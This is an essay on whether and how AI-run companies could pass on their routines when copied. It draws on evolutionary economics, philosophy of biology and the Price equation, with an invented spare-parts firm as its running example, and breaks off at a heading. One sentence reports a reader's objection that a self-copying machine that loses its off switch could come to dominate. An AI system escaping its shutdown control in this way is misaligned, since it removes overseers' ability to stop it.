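# What Serves as the Replicator in an AI-Run Organization

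## Routines as the genes of firms, and what changes when AI runs the firm

Evolutionary economics explains how industries change through variation, inheritance and selection among firms. Its best-known modern statement is *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), by the American economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter. They proposed that a firm's routines, meaning its regular and repeatable ways of doing things, carry its character from one year to the next and from one site to another, much as genes carry an organism's. Biologists and philosophers call anything that fills this role a replicator, meaning that it gives rise to copies and its variations reappear in them.

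An AI-run company is a business in which AI agents make the daily decisions and do the work, whether or not humans own or oversee it. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model works through a task step by step, using other software. Such a company has few or no employees who could learn and retain its routines. It does have files, rented services and legal relationships, and any of these might carry its character into a new company set up as a copy. There are few documented cases of AI-run companies founding other companies, so the inquiry has to start from the theory of human firms.

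### Nelson and Winter's theory

Nelson and Winter wrote against the textbook account, in which a firm acts like a single rational person and chooses whatever is most profitable. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, traces their book to his own earlier work and to their conversations at the RAND Corporation between 1966 and 1968. Milton Friedman had argued in 1953 that economists need not study how managers decide, because competition would bring about profit-maximizing behaviour. Winter built simple models of an industry under that kind of selection and found that Friedman's conclusion depended on several unstated assumptions.

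Nelson and Winter's other source was research at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, where Richard Cyert, James March and Herbert Simon studied firms by direct observation. They found that large companies set prices, output levels and input mixes through standard operating procedures and local problem-solving rather than by optimizing. Nelson and Winter combined the two lines of work into a theory in which firms follow rules, and success in the market determines which rules become common.

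Nelson and Winter wrote that routines "play the role that genes play in biological evolutionary theory", a sentence that Stańczyk-Hugiet (2014) takes as her motto in *Routines in the process of organizational evolution*. The comparison rests on the observations that a routine can outlast the people who carry it out, that firms in the same trade have different routines for the same job, and that a routine becomes more common when the firms that use it grow. She lists the kinds that Nelson and Winter distinguished: operating routines govern short-term behaviour, a second kind governs how a firm's capital grows or shrinks from one period to the next, and search routines modify the others over time.

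Alder Parts, an invented firm, sells spare parts for household appliances by post. At first, when a customer received the wrong part, a clerk posted the right one only after the customer's return arrived. This is an operating routine. Whenever profits dip, the manager reads through a year of complaints to find out why customers do not come back. This is a search routine, and one such reading leads to a new operating routine. On orders under 30 dollars, the clerk now sends the right part the same day and lets the customer keep the wrong one.

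More customers come back. The owner follows the firm's usual policy of investing spare profit in new capacity, opens a second warehouse, and sends two experienced clerks there to train the staff. The replacement rule now covers about twice as many orders. A rival hires one of the clerks and adopts the rule, while a third firm keeps the old practice, loses business and closes. The new rule ends up covering a larger share of all orders in the trade, although nobody compared every possible rule and chose the best.

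Winter distinguishes the "nominal routine", the procedure as prescribed, from the true routine, the pattern people actually repeat. Alder's handbook may set the limit at 30 dollars while the clerks approve anything up to 40. The 40-dollar practice is the one that customers encounter and that affects profit.

Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss objected in 2005 that the account placed routines at the level of the organization and neglected the individuals who perform them. Winter replied that he and Nelson had started from the skills of experienced individuals, and that later psychology had supported them. He relies mainly on an experiment by Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan (1994), who studied pairs of people and concluded that organizations store routines as procedural memory, the memory of practised skills. On this view, Alder's replacement rule is stored in the trained habits of several people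 who prompt one another. An AI-run company has no such people, so we have to ask again where its routines are stored.

### The thing people copy and the thing that competes

The philosopher of biology David Hull distinguished replicators, such as genes, from interactors, such as the organisms that face predators and bad winters. An interactor deals with its surroundings directly and as a single unit, with the result that some replicators leave more copies than others. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) applied this distinction to Nelson and Winter's theory in *The Firm as an Interactor*. They treat habits and routines as the replicators of economic life and the firm as the interactor, whose success or failure determines which routines spread.

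They define a habit as an individual's acquired propensity to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. A routine is a group's disposition to produce a conditional sequence of behaviour, in which one member's action cues the next member's. Both are distinct from the behaviour itself and can persist without it. A habit may lie unused for years, and a firm that closes at the weekend keeps its routines because it retains the capacity to perform them.

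A cell copies its genetic code directly when it divides, but a new clerk at Alder learns the replacement rule by watching a colleague, doing the same, and in time forming a habit. Hodgson and Knudsen point out that the two clerks then resemble each other in behaviour, but probably not in the state of their nerves. They also point out that changes acquired on the job can be passed on. If the experienced clerk has recently begun to put a handwritten apology in each parcel, for reasons unrelated to the rule, the trainee may pick up that habit too, because the trainee copies visible conduct. Biologists associate this pattern of inheritance with Lamarck and do not find it in genes.

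Hodgson and Knudsen regard this as possible but see a drawback. If every passing quirk is copied, selection has nothing stable to work on, so they look for mechanisms that keep copying faithful, such as pressure to conform and incentives to follow established practice. They concede that habits and routines last less long than genes and are copied less accurately, and they leave it to empirical research to settle whether replication in economic life is faithful enough for Darwinian principles to apply. In their account, copying between firms is harder still. It happens when employees change jobs, when consultants carry a method from client to client, or when one organization gives another written instructions and a good deal of personal example. Complex organizations are recent and have not had the millions of years that humans had to become good imitators.

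Hodgson and Knudsen set out four minimal conditions for an interactor to show that the firm is the interactor. Write p(i,j) for the probability that i expires if j expires, and ε for a small positive number. First, an interactor w must have a set of component replicators, each of which, r, almost certainly expires if w does, so p(r,w) ≥ 1−ε. Second, each component must be part of the structure of w and interact with the outside world through it. Third, any replicator or interactor x outside the set must be nearly independent of w, so that both p(x,w) and p(w,x) are below ε. Fourth, the properties of w must determine how many successors its components can expect in a given environment.

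Hodgson and Knudsen argue that a firm qualifies as an interactor. Its routines usually vanish when it goes bankrupt, and they multiply when it expands or when others imitate it. Employees' personal habits do not count as components of the firm, because people take them to their next job. A team within a firm seldom qualifies as an interactor, because it normally dissolves when the firm does. A team may survive a merger inside the acquiring company, but the research they review suggests that teams and routines rarely come through a merger intact.

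### The objection that firms hardly copy at all

All of this assumes that copying in business is accurate enough to matter. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) denied this in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. He granted that corporations compete, vary, occasionally spin off new companies and sometimes die, but he questioned how much a spinoff resembles its parent company. Much of a corporation's personality comes from a few senior officers, he argued, and a chief executive cannot be duplicated for the spinoff.

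DNA, by contrast, copies itself with roughly 10^-8 errors per base per generation, so a gene of a thousand bases is copied about 100,000 times for every error. This accuracy lets selection succeed even when it works very slowly. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene that gives a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, after which another gene that depends on it can begin to spread. If each company keeps half of what made its source distinctive, only a sixteenth is left after four generations, and anything selection achieved before then is mostly lost.

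He used the Price equation, a formula for how selection changes the average trait of a population, to draw up a list of conditions under which evolution can build complex adaptations. Entities must replicate. They must differ substantially in their characteristics and in how much they reproduce, and these differences must stay correlated. Their characteristics must be heritable with high fidelity over many generations. Newcomers must frequently make up a significant fraction of the breeding population. All of this must hold through many iterations.

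Corporations fall short on copying fidelity and number of generations. Bankruptcy still removes incompetent firms, but Yudkowsky compares this to long-lived stars outnumbering short-lived ones in the night sky, even though stars don't pass their longevity on to later stars. He concludes that when a company has an intricate and effective design, people thought of it, and the market contributed a few bits of information by letting the company survive.

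A second case in the same post shows the opposite problem and matters more for software. Yudkowsky imagines tiny machines that build copies of themselves from encrypted instructions, so that a single altered bit ruins all of the instructions. These machines hardly evolve, because their nearly perfect copying leaves almost no variation for selection to act on. Evolution requires copying that is highly accurate but still lets some heritable differences through.

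Readers raised two serious objections under the post. One pointed out that a single step of selection can have important results. If one machine in a population of self-copying devices loses its off switch, its descendants can take over without a long accumulation of improvements. The other observed that a successful idea is likely to pass from one corporation to another "without anything like biological reproduction entering the picture". Yudkowsky asks whether whole firms reproduce, but Nelson and Winter's theory requires only that routines do, through growth and imitation, as when the rival hired Alder's clerk. His figures are therefore a weaker argument against routines as replicators than against firms, though fidelity remains a problem because outsiders copy routines imprecisely.

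Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that evolution requires replication, variation and selection, and that corporations have only the last two. Economists have long found large and lasting differences in efficiency between companies. If excellent companies could clone themselves, their offspring should have taken over one industry after another and then lost out to still better offspring, but this has not happened. When a large company spins off a division, the new company may lack whatever made the original good. Companies consist of people and have no "corporate DNA" that anyone could extract and insert elsewhere.

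Branwen contrasts this with software, where an engineer can copy a strong program, such as the game-playing system AlphaZero, any number of times without loss of strength and then improve the copies. He adds that even with better copying, selection by bankruptcy would be slow and expensive. A bankruptcy gives one bit of feedback on millions or billions of decisions, without showing which were at fault, so good decisions are more common among the survivors only on average, over many companies.

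### Chains that copy a template

Some businesses do copy themselves deliberately, and with success. Winter and Szulanski (2001), in *Replication as strategy*, studied companies that create and run large numbers of similar outlets, an approach often associated with McDonald's, and counted more than 60 industries in which such companies were active. (They call a company of this type a "replicator". Here that word keeps its evolutionary sense, and such companies are chains.)

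*Replication as Strategy* describes two phases. In the first, the company explores by trying out and refining versions of its business model. In the second, it stabilizes the model and copies it on a large scale. During the first phase it needs to learn the "Arrow core", named after the economist Kenneth Arrow, which is the knowledge of which features of the business are worth copying and how to reproduce them. The company may hold this knowledge as a template, one working outlet that serves as the pattern for the rest. It may also hold it as a more abstract formula that specifies locations, procedures and products. During the copying phase, the company keeps the template unchanged and aims to copy it exactly.

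Exact copying has a disadvantage, since an outlet in a new town may need to differ. Researchers on replication describe a dilemma between precision, which preserves what works, and adaptation, which lets the company learn and fit local conditions. *Reproducing Knowledge: Inaccurate Replication and Failure in Franchise Organizations*, by Winter, Szulanski and colleagues, examines the question in a large longitudinal sample. IKEA seems to have managed the dilemma differently. *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (2009), a post by Anna Jonsson's co-author about a study of the company, reports that IKEA did not follow the rigid two-phase scheme. The title suggests that the knowledge worth copying kept changing and that IKEA kept following it.

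Chains show that a business can reproduce a complex way of working many times over, which Yudkowsky's and Branwen's arguments would not lead one to expect. Their success depends on head office setting up every outlet from the same template, so that no outlet descends from another. Copying errors in one outlet therefore do not spread to others, which keeps fidelity high across hundreds of sites. Improvements do not spread either, unless managers at head office notice them and add them to the template. The line of descent is only one generation long, and chains improve mostly through intelligent revision of the template, rather than through accumulated selection as in nature. Most research on replication has also dealt with fairly simple organizations such as food franchises. Chains are therefore a counterexample to the claim that firms cannot copy, but they do not show whether independent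 companies could form long lineages in which each is the source of the next.

### What AI agents would make copyable

Branwen's explanation for the missing clones is that companies consist of people. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the podcaster and writer Dwarkesh Patel (2025) asks what happens when that explanation no longer holds. He imagines a company in which every worker and manager is an AI that can do basically anything a human can. He argues that such a company could copy its best engineer a million times, copy whole teams whose skills are known to fit together, and put copies of its chief executive in every management post. Because it could also clone its culture, institutional knowledge and operational excellence, which human firms cannot do, he argues that it would evolve in a way human firms never have.

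Patel labels the essay loose speculation and says he is "25% sure this roughly describes how firms of AGIs will actually work". By AGI (artificial general intelligence) he means human-level systems, and he states that he is not predicting the next generation of models. He agrees with Branwen that internal planning needs an outside check, and he expects profit and loss in the market to keep providing it.

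The claim that an AI-run company can be copied is plausible, because anyone can duplicate a file without error, but Patel is less clear about what gets copied. In one passage it is a worker, with skills, judgment and tacit knowledge intact. In another the unit of replication is a team, "whatever collection of talent has proven most effective". Elsewhere a central AI sends out specialized versions of itself and reabsorbs what they have learned. Patel allows that this might happen through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to the model's weights, each of which would store the knowledge in a different place.

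Later in the essay he argues that the essence of a firm is its intellectual property. General Motors could clone someone with the skills of a Tesla engineer, he suggests, and would still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the driving data behind it. That example undercuts the simpler version of his claim. If every company can get copies of the same staff, companies must differ in something else, and selection between them can act only on those differences.

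Alder Parts can make the alternatives definite. Suppose that AI agents have replaced the clerks and managers. One agent answers customers, another orders stock, a third sets prices, and a human owner reads a weekly report. The agents all run on a model that Alder rents from an AI developer. The business does well, and the owner uses it as the pattern for a second company, Birch Parts, which sells spare parts for garden machines. Alder is then the source company and Birch the new company. Birch's agents, like Alder's, send a free replacement on small orders. Six components could have carried that routine across, or carried part of it:

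- Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that fix how an AI model responds; the rented model may simply lean towards generous treatment of customers, in which case any company using it would show the same tendency.
- A system prompt is the standing text that a model reads before it does any work, and Alder's contains one sentence that states the 30-dollar rule.
- A memory store holds the notes, records and logs that agents write while working and read later, among them a note at Alder that buyers of a certain hinge usually need the left-hand version.
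- Tool code comprises the programs that an agent can call and the software that runs it in a loop, such as Alder's refund program, which blocks any free replacement above 30 dollars.
- Contracts bind the company to suppliers, customers and service providers; one of Alder's suppliers has agreed to bear the cost of parts that do not fit, and without that agreement the rule would lose money.
- Capital structure means who has financed the company and with what claims on its income and control, for example a lender who may demand repayment if Alder's margins fall too far and who therefore limits how generous the rule can be.

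Some of the older distinctions still apply. The sentence in Alder's prompt is a nominal routine in Winter's sense, and the true routine is whatever the agents do when a customer writes in. Copying the prompt duplicates the instruction itself, so Birch's agents don't have to learn it by watching a colleague, and the copying avoids the loss that Hodgson and Knudsen found when habits are copied. Copying the memory store would again allow Lamarckian inheritance, because Birch would receive the notes that Alder's agents wrote from experience. The rented model is in the same position as the old clerks' habits. If Alder goes bankrupt, the model will keep serving the developer's other customers, so by Hodgson and Knudsen's first condition it is not a component of Alder. If the owner deletes the 30-dollar sentence from Birch's copy of the prompt and the agents still send free replacements, the routine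 must have reached Birch at least partly by another route.

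## The tests a component has to pass to count as a replicator

Birch Parts may treat its customers the way Alder Parts does because Birch received something from Alder, because both companies rent the same model, or because most spare-parts dealers would do the same. The resemblance alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. Philosophers of biology faced a similar problem in explaining why genes are replicators but thumbs are not, although both reappear in every generation. Their definitions apply to companies with little change.

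### What makes one thing a copy of another

In *The Replicator in Retrospect* (2000), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives two conditions for Y to be a replicate, or copy, of X. Y must resemble X in the relevant respects, and X must have helped cause Y in a way that explains the resemblance. A photocopy meets both conditions. The machine does nearly all the work, but the words appear on the new page because they were on the old one.

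A replicator therefore need not copy itself. The geneticist Richard Lewontin had objected that calling genes "self-replicating" credits them with a mysterious power, when proteins make the new genes, using the old ones as models. Godfrey-Smith accepts the objection and suggests that "replicatee" would often be the better word. He also uses the concept to explain less than some biologists had. Replicators help explain how differences pass from parents to offspring, but only the whole life cycle explains how a complex organism is rebuilt each generation. Similarly, a prompt might explain why Birch replaces cheap parts for free and a rival does not, without explaining how Birch came to be a working company.

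Thumbs recur reliably but fail this test, because a parent who loses a thumb in an accident still has children with two. Godfrey-Smith calls a structure with several transmissible states a replicator variable, and each state a variant. The limit on Alder's free replacements is a variable, and 30 dollars and 40 dollars are two of its variants. A component can transmit some kinds of change and not others. Suppose software sets up Birch from Alder's files, keeping the rules in the prompt and filling in a new company name. Any edit to the rules will reach Birch, but an edit to the name will not, though both are in the same file.

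Copying can pass through a different medium. A young bird learns its song from sound waves, stores it in its nervous system, and passes it on as sound waves, and Godfrey-Smith still regards such songs as good candidates for replicators. Birch's owner might do something comparable by having an agent read a year of Alder's letters to customers and write instructions from them, so that the 30-dollar rule goes from text to conduct and back to text. Each additional step or contributor makes it harder to identify one thing in Alder that is responsible for the resemblance. Godfrey-Smith thinks that human culture is mostly like this and that genuine cultural replicators might therefore be rare.

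Hodgson and Knudsen also use a stricter list by Robert Aunger (2002), who extended a definition by Dan Sperber. Aunger's four conditions are:

- Causation: the source takes part in the process that produces the copy.
- Similarity: the copy is like the source in the relevant respects.
- Information transfer: the process gets the information that makes the two alike from the source itself.
- Duplication: one thing gives rise to two or more.

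Aunger added the duplication test, which separates copying from moving. If the owner shuts Alder down and carries on with the same files under the name of Birch, the 30-dollar rule has survived but has not replicated. The information transfer test excludes a less obvious case. Suppose the owner asks a contractor to build "another company like Alder", and the contractor, who has never seen Alder's prompt, writes a generous replacement rule from general experience. Alder helped cause Birch, the two rules are alike, and there are now two companies instead of one. But the content of Birch's rule came from the contractor, so it is not a replicate of Alder's rule.

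Hodgson and Knudsen observe that neither definition specifies which respects are relevant. Anyone testing a component therefore has to name the trait first, such as the share of orders a company refunds.

### Four questions to put to each component

For an AI-run company, these conditions come down to four questions that an observer can answer from records and experiments.

1. Does a new company receive a copy of the component from its source? Aunger's causation, information transfer and duplication all bear on this.
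2. How much of the component survives the copying? Similarity here becomes a quantity.
3. Do changes to the component persist into later copies? They do not if, for example, the set-up software restores the factory settings each time.
4. Do differences in the component change how companies fare?

The last question, whether a component affects the company's fortunes, goes beyond the definitions of copying. If Alder's owner had named its customer agent Robin, and every company in the line had kept the name without any effect on sales, the name would still be a replicator. Kim Sterelny, Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison proposed in 1996 that replicators owe their status partly to natural selection, which has favoured them for what they contribute to development. Godfrey-Smith objected that a replicator could be permanently neutral and change only by chance. He added that if evolution needed replicators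 and replicators needed a history of selection, neither could have started. For companies, the question still has to be on the list, because Nelson and Winter's claim concerns routines that spread when the firms that use them do well.

### How quickly imperfect copying loses its contents

If a share r of what is distinctive in a component survives each copying, then r^n survives n copyings. Half is gone after ln 0.5 / ln r copyings.

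| Share surviving one copying | Left after 5 | Left after 20 | Half lost after about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | under 0.001% | 1 copying |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 7 copyings |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 69 copyings |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 693 copyings |

Going from 90% to 99% makes the contents last ten times as long. The formula assumes that every part of the component is equally at risk each time. If some passages are so basic that nobody ever changes them, the loss is quick at first and then slows.

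Copying a computer file introduces almost no errors, so r depends mainly on changes made between one copying and the next. Birch receives Alder's prompt intact, but its owner rewrites a tenth of it before using Birch as the source for a third company. The interval for measuring r should therefore run from when a company is set up to when someone copies it, which gives an r of 0.9 in this case.

The result also depends on the size of the unit. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2009) gives an error rate for human cells of about 3 × 10^-10 per base at each cell division. With about 6 × 10^9 bases in the cell, each division adds some 1.8 errors of the simplest kind. At the same rate, a gene of a thousand bases has an error about once in three million divisions, so it is almost always copied exactly even though the complete set of DNA usually isn't. The same applies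 to a prompt of 200 instructions if each has an independent 99% chance of surviving each copying. A given instruction will probably last for dozens of copyings, but the chance that all 200 survive even one is only 13%.

How faithfully a variant must be copied depends on the advantage it brings. The biologist George Williams, whose 1966 book inspired much of this literature, counted hereditary information as a gene in the evolutionary sense only if selection for or against it was several or many times stronger than its own rate of change. Suppose that companies with a certain rule give rise to 5% more new companies than others do, and that a share r of those new companies keep the rule. While the rule is rare, its frequency multiplies by about 1.05 × r each generation. It grows by 4% a generation at r = 0.99 and shrinks by more than 5% at r = 0.9, although the rule is equally useful in both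 cases. The break-even point is near r = 0.95.

### The Price equation, term by term

The Price equation, which Yudkowsky used for his list of conditions, keeps an exact account of both effects. In full, George Price's formula reads

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the value of the trait in a source company, say its refund rate, and z̄ is the average over all source companies. Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. The variable w is the number of new companies set up from a given source, and w̄ is its average.

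The term Cov(w, z) / w̄ measures selection. The covariance is positive if companies with more of the trait tend to be the source of more new companies, and zero if the two are unrelated. In the remaining term, Δz is the gap in the trait between a source company and the average of the new companies set up from it. E averages this gap over all sources, weighting each by its number of new companies. The whole term measures changes during transmission, such as those caused by poor copying, later edits or a change in surroundings.

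The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001, revised 2022) gives an example in which selection raises the average size of a population despite poor inheritance. One entity has size 0.75 and leaves three offspring, with sizes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.95. Another has size 1 and leaves four, with sizes 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1. The average size starts at 0.875. The selection term is +0.0179, because the larger entity has more offspring. The transmission term is -0.0143, because the offspring averages, 0.85 and 0.9, are closer to the middle than their parents' sizes. The sum is +0.0036, so the average in the next generation is 0.8786. This increase is a fifth of what selection would achieve if offspring matched their parents on average.

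Yudkowsky, in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, gives a simpler version of the Price equation with only the selection term, and adds that it needs a correction when, for example, better nutrition makes people with the same genes taller. Similarly, if the developer of a model that AI-run companies rent releases a better version, average performance may rise across a whole trade in a week. All of that rise belongs in the transmission term, since no company has left more copies than another. Yudkowsky also points out that the equation uses covariance, which, unlike correlation, depends on the size of the differences. Two traits can be perfectly correlated, yet selection on one of them achieves almost nothing if it barely varies.

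To fill in w and Δz, an observer has to know which company came from which. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, which applies the Price equation to culture, notes that among living things descent runs in only one direction and the modes of descent are stable. It also sets out the view that culture is so different that people studying it would do better to start without the Darwinian analogy. A company that takes its prompt from one source and its software from another presents this difficulty, and a single w for the whole company cannot describe it.

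### Selection without replicators

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, only two of the seven offspring match their parent, and neither parent's offspring match it on average. The encyclopedia therefore describes the population as one without replication, though it still evolves by selection. Lewontin stated the general conditions for such evolution in 1970: a population must vary, the variation must affect how many offspring its members leave, and offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the population, however that resemblance comes about. Godfrey-Smith concluded in 2000 that replicators are one family of mechanisms for heredity, and the encyclopedia reports that his 2009 book called the replicator analysis a "special case" of Lewontin's older view. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014)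 sorts models of culture in a similar way, with replicative models as one of three nested types.

Heritability measures this resemblance. In the simplest definition, it is the slope of the line relating the average trait of offspring to the trait of their parents. The two parents in the example differ by 0.25 and the averages of their offspring differ by 0.05, so the heritability is 0.2. If source companies whose refund rates differ by 10 points have new companies whose rates differ by 6 points on average, the heritability of the refund rate is 0.6. Heritability can equal 1 without faithful copying. In a second version of the example, the entity of size 1 has offspring of sizes 0.75, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.25, so their average matches the parent's size although none of them does.

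*Review of Peter Godfrey Smiths Darwinian* (2015), which discusses the 2009 book, explains that low heritability still sets a limit, because too much change between generations rules out any significant Darwinian process. The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat has partly defended replicators on related grounds. He argues that when offspring differ from their parents, something other than selection is adding variation, much as mutation does, so the outcome is a mixture of processes. On this reading, the replicator analysis describes what selection would do by itself, and the older recipe describes the mixture.

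### Reproducers, and copying by outside machinery

The philosopher James Griesemer proposed replacing replicators with reproducers. In his account, offspring must be made partly of material that once belonged to the parent, and they must develop before they can reproduce. Alder's second warehouse would have fit this account when it had human staff, because two of Alder's clerks went there and trained the others.

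Godfrey-Smith challenged the requirement that parents pass material to their offspring with the example of retroviruses such as HIV. An infected cell builds each new virus out of its own materials, following a genetic sequence that the old virus supplies. No part of the old virus need end up in the new one, yet retroviruses plainly evolve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Griesemer thinks that Godfrey-Smith reads the requirement too strictly, and Griesemer's main concern is that parents cause their offspring. There seems to be good reason not to adopt the strict reading, because nothing a company hands on as a file could then count as reproduction. The copy sits on a different machine and shares no matter with the original.

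Griesemer's emphasis on development is more useful. On its first day, Birch has Alder's files but no customers, stock or habits of its own, so we can learn little about what it inherited from its refund rate that day. The comparison should wait until Birch has traded for a while.

Godfrey-Smith sorts reproducers into three kinds. Simple reproducers, such as bacteria, reproduce with their own machinery. Collective reproducers, such as buffalo herds and many-celled animals, have parts that can themselves reproduce. Scaffolded reproducers, such as viruses and chromosomes, depend on something else to copy them. He also applies this last category to culture. A prompt file, like any other component passed on as a file, is a scaffolded reproducer because a person or a program has to copy it.

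A component that needs scaffolding to be copied can still be a replicator, just as a page copied by a photocopier can. But the fidelity of the copies then depends partly on the outside machinery. If a new version of the set-up software starts to shorten long prompts, every prompt that passes through it immediately loses some heritability, although the prompts themselves have not changed. Whoever operates the machinery also decides what to copy. An owner who copies only Alder's profitable habits is doing some of the selecting himself, so the number of copies reflects his opinion of what made Alder profitable as well as how well Alder did in the market.

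### What a heritability figure cannot tell

One could study inheritance between companies without identifying a replicator. It would be enough to collect pairs of source and new companies, measure a trait in each, and calculate the slope, without asking which file or contract carried the trait. This works even where the causes are too scattered for any one component to be responsible, and it doesn't force the facts into a category that suits genes. Godfrey-Smith himself allowed that "replicator" might be most useful as a loose word, like "tree".

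A heritability figure alone is no guide to changing a trait. If the heritability of refund rates is 0.6 and a regulator or an owner wants lower rates in the next generation of companies, the figure doesn't show whether to edit the prompts, switch the model or renegotiate with suppliers. It is also unreliable once circumstances change, because it describes the companies and conditions it came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a recent proposal to count any structure that reappears in each generation, whatever caused it to reappear. Without the causal connections between generations, it becomes hard to predict how a population will change.

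Heritability also needs variation. If every company in the sample uses the same prompt, differences in prompts cannot explain differences in refund rates, so the prompt contributes nothing to the slope even though it sets the policy in every company and is copied perfectly.

A component's heritability doesn't measure how much it could still evolve. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry distinguished replicators that can exist in only a few forms from those that can exist in an indefinitely large number, and argued that continuing, creative evolution needs the second kind. A refund setting with three positions and a free-text refund instruction could be equally heritable today, but only the instruction can pass on any policy that someone can write down.

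### The swap test

One way to test the causal clause in Godfrey-Smith's definition is to exchange one component between two companies that differ in some trait, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the trait moves with the component. Comparing two components requires trying all four combinations of the companies' versions on the same work.

Suppose that Alder and Birch have drifted apart in the year since the copying. Birch's owner has tightened its instructions and moved it from model X to model Y. Alder now pays refunds on 12% of orders and Birch on 2%. A tester gives each combination of instructions and model the same batch of customer letters, with these invented results:

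| Refund rate | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's instructions | 12% | 10% |
| Birch's instructions | 4% | 2% |

Changing the instructions shifts the refund rate by 8 points on either model, and changing the model shifts it by 2 points under either set of instructions. The instructions therefore account for 8 of the 10 points between the two companies, and the model accounts for the other 2. An owner who wants a third company to give refunds as generously as Alder should copy the instructions first.

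The size of the batch matters because small gaps can arise by chance. With a thousand letters for each combination, the gap between 12% and 10% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so that gap alone might be an accident. The gap between 12% and 4% is more than six times its standard error.

Now take a different trait, the share of tasks that the agents finish correctly, and suppose that the results look like this:

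| Completion rate | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's instructions | 90% | 60% |
| Birch's instructions | 60% | 90% |

Each set of instructions averages 75% across the models, and each model averages 75% across the instructions. The high rate depends on the match between instructions and model, perhaps because each company has adjusted its instructions over many months to the quirks of the model it uses. A tester who tried only one exchange would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Giving Alder the instructions from Birch cuts its completion rate from 90% to 60%, which seems to show that Alder's instructions are responsible for its good performance. Giving Alder the other model instead causes the same drop, which seems to show that the model is responsible.

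Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes in every generation, so only short stretches of DNA last long enough to be replicators. Asexual organisms pass on their genome whole, and Richard Dawkins was willing to treat that whole genome as a single replicator. By the same reasoning, instructions and model form a single replicator for the completion rate as long as every new company receives them together.

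The swap test has two limitations. It shows that a trait depends on a component, but not that new companies receive the component from their source. Exchanging the companies' lenders might also change their refund rates, but that would not mean Birch inherited Alder's lender. The test also misses a component's effect when both companies have identical copies, because exchanging them changes nothing. The tester then has to create a difference, for example by deleting the 30-dollar sentence from one of the prompts.

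### Resemblance and growth mistaken for copying

The easiest mistake is to confuse the effect of a shared supplier with inheritance. Suppose Alder and Birch rent the same model and both write unusually apologetic letters. If the model writes such letters for everyone, a company that rents it but has never had contact with Alder will write them too. The resemblance is therefore evidence of descent only if Alder and Birch resemble each other more than either resembles an unrelated customer of the same developer.

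Another check is when a change takes effect. When the developer changes the model, Alder and Birch change on the same day. When Alder's owner edits Alder's prompt, the edit reaches only companies copied from Alder afterwards, unless Birch still reads its prompt from Alder's files. Birch may still have inherited its choice of supplier. If Alder's files name the developer and Birch's owner kept that line, the name was copied from Alder to Birch, but the model was not.

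Rules imposed from outside raise the same problem. Hodgson and Knudsen count it as replication when a third organization, such as the state or an employers' association, makes many firms adopt a routine. By Godfrey-Smith's definition, this is replication from one firm to another only if the first firm's practice accounts for the second's. If consumer law requires every seller to accept returns for two weeks, Alder and Birch have the same return period because of the law, and Birch's would be the same if Alder had never existed.

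The opposite mistake is to count growth as copying, and biologists have argued over the distinction for decades. A grove of quaking aspen can look like thousands of separate trees but grow from a single root system. Strawberries and violets send out runners that become new plants and can easily break off. The ecologist Daniel Janzen described all the dandelions that descend asexually from one fertilized seed as a single scattered individual, like a large tree without a trunk. Godfrey-Smith rejects the principle behind such claims, that a new individual must be genetically new. Bacteria divide into nearly identical cells, and if that were only growth, they would hardly reproduce, yet they obviously evolve.

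For companies, too, genetic novelty doesn't help distinguish growth from reproduction, and independence is a better guide. When Alder runs fifty instances of its customer agent in December instead of five, it has grown. If it opens a shop for garden machines under the same legal entity, with the same bank account and suppliers, it has still grown, because one bankruptcy would end both shops. Birch has its own accounts and can fail while Alder survives, which is close to Hodgson and Knudsen's condition that separate interactors be nearly independent. The case is less clear if Birch keeps its own accounts but reads and writes Alder's memory store over a network. Birch is then more like an aspen stem on a common root, because a corrupted store would harm both companies.

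Fifty instances that read one prompt file will agree perfectly, so an observer who counted them as fifty copies would report 100% fidelity without having seen any inheritance. A company's growth makes its routines more common in its industry, as Nelson and Winter said, but it does not test whether those routines can spread to another company.

A routine can also become more common without growth or copying. Price's general theory includes this case as subset selection, in which the later population is what remains of the earlier one. Suppose five of ten companies follow the 30-dollar rule and three of the other five go bankrupt. The rule's share rises from 50% to 71%. This is selection, but it creates no new company in which to look for a replicator.

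## Recording what a new company receives from the one it was copied from

A written record of the copying can settle whether a new company received a component from its source. For an AI-run company, that record can be fairly complete, because much of the company consists of files. Paperclip, an open-source program for running companies of AI agents, can export a company as a folder of text files and create another company from that folder. If Alder and Birch both ran on Paperclip, we could use its documentation to list each component Birch received from Alder.

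In Paperclip, people create a company on a server, give it a goal, hire agents with job titles such as CEO or engineer, and act as the company's board. The agents are outside programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and each connects to Paperclip through software called an adapter. When a "heartbeat" wakes an agent, it looks up its tasks, does some work, reports and stops.

Paperclip's *Agent Companies Specification* defines the layout of the folder. It extends Agent Skills, an existing format for packaging instructions to agents, and is meant for any program that runs companies of agents. The specification is still labeled v1-draft. It has its own GitHub organization, Agent Companies, whose only repository has 78 stars, while Paperclip's main program has about 79,000. For now, the specification is mainly evidence of how Paperclip packs its own companies.

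### What each file carries

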